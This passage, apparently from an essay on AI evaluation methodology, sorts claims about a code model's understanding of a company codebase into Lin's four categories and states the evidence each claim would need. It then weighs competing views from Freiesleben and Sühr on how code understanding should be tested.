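| Claim | Lin's category | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds the code our staff ask for | Tool use | Accuracy on the company's own code, including when staff reword the request |
| The model understands our codebase | Behavioural characterisation | Success at several tasks that require understanding, with controls for names, memorised code and prompt wording |
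| The model understands it as our programmers do | Human simulation | The same pattern of successes and errors as programmers, across different prompts and tasks |
| The model shows how programmers understand code | Cognitive modelling | Internal processes that tell researchers something about human thinking |

Invariance between people and models matters in the third row. A model that handles the comma operator easily but misreads `013` might still understand a codebase well, though not in the way programmers do.

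A company that only wants working repairs can avoid claiming that the model understands code. It can test the model as a tool by having it repair a sample of old bugs in the company's own code and asking its programmers to check the results. It would need a stronger claim only if it expected the model to handle problems unlike those in the sample.

Lin's framework cannot determine what belongs in the second row, because that depends on what code understanding is. Freiesleben would fill it with tasks drawn from research on programmers, while Sühr and colleagues would use dimensions found by studying models. Both lists could well include predicting the effects of a change, which a needle test does not measure.
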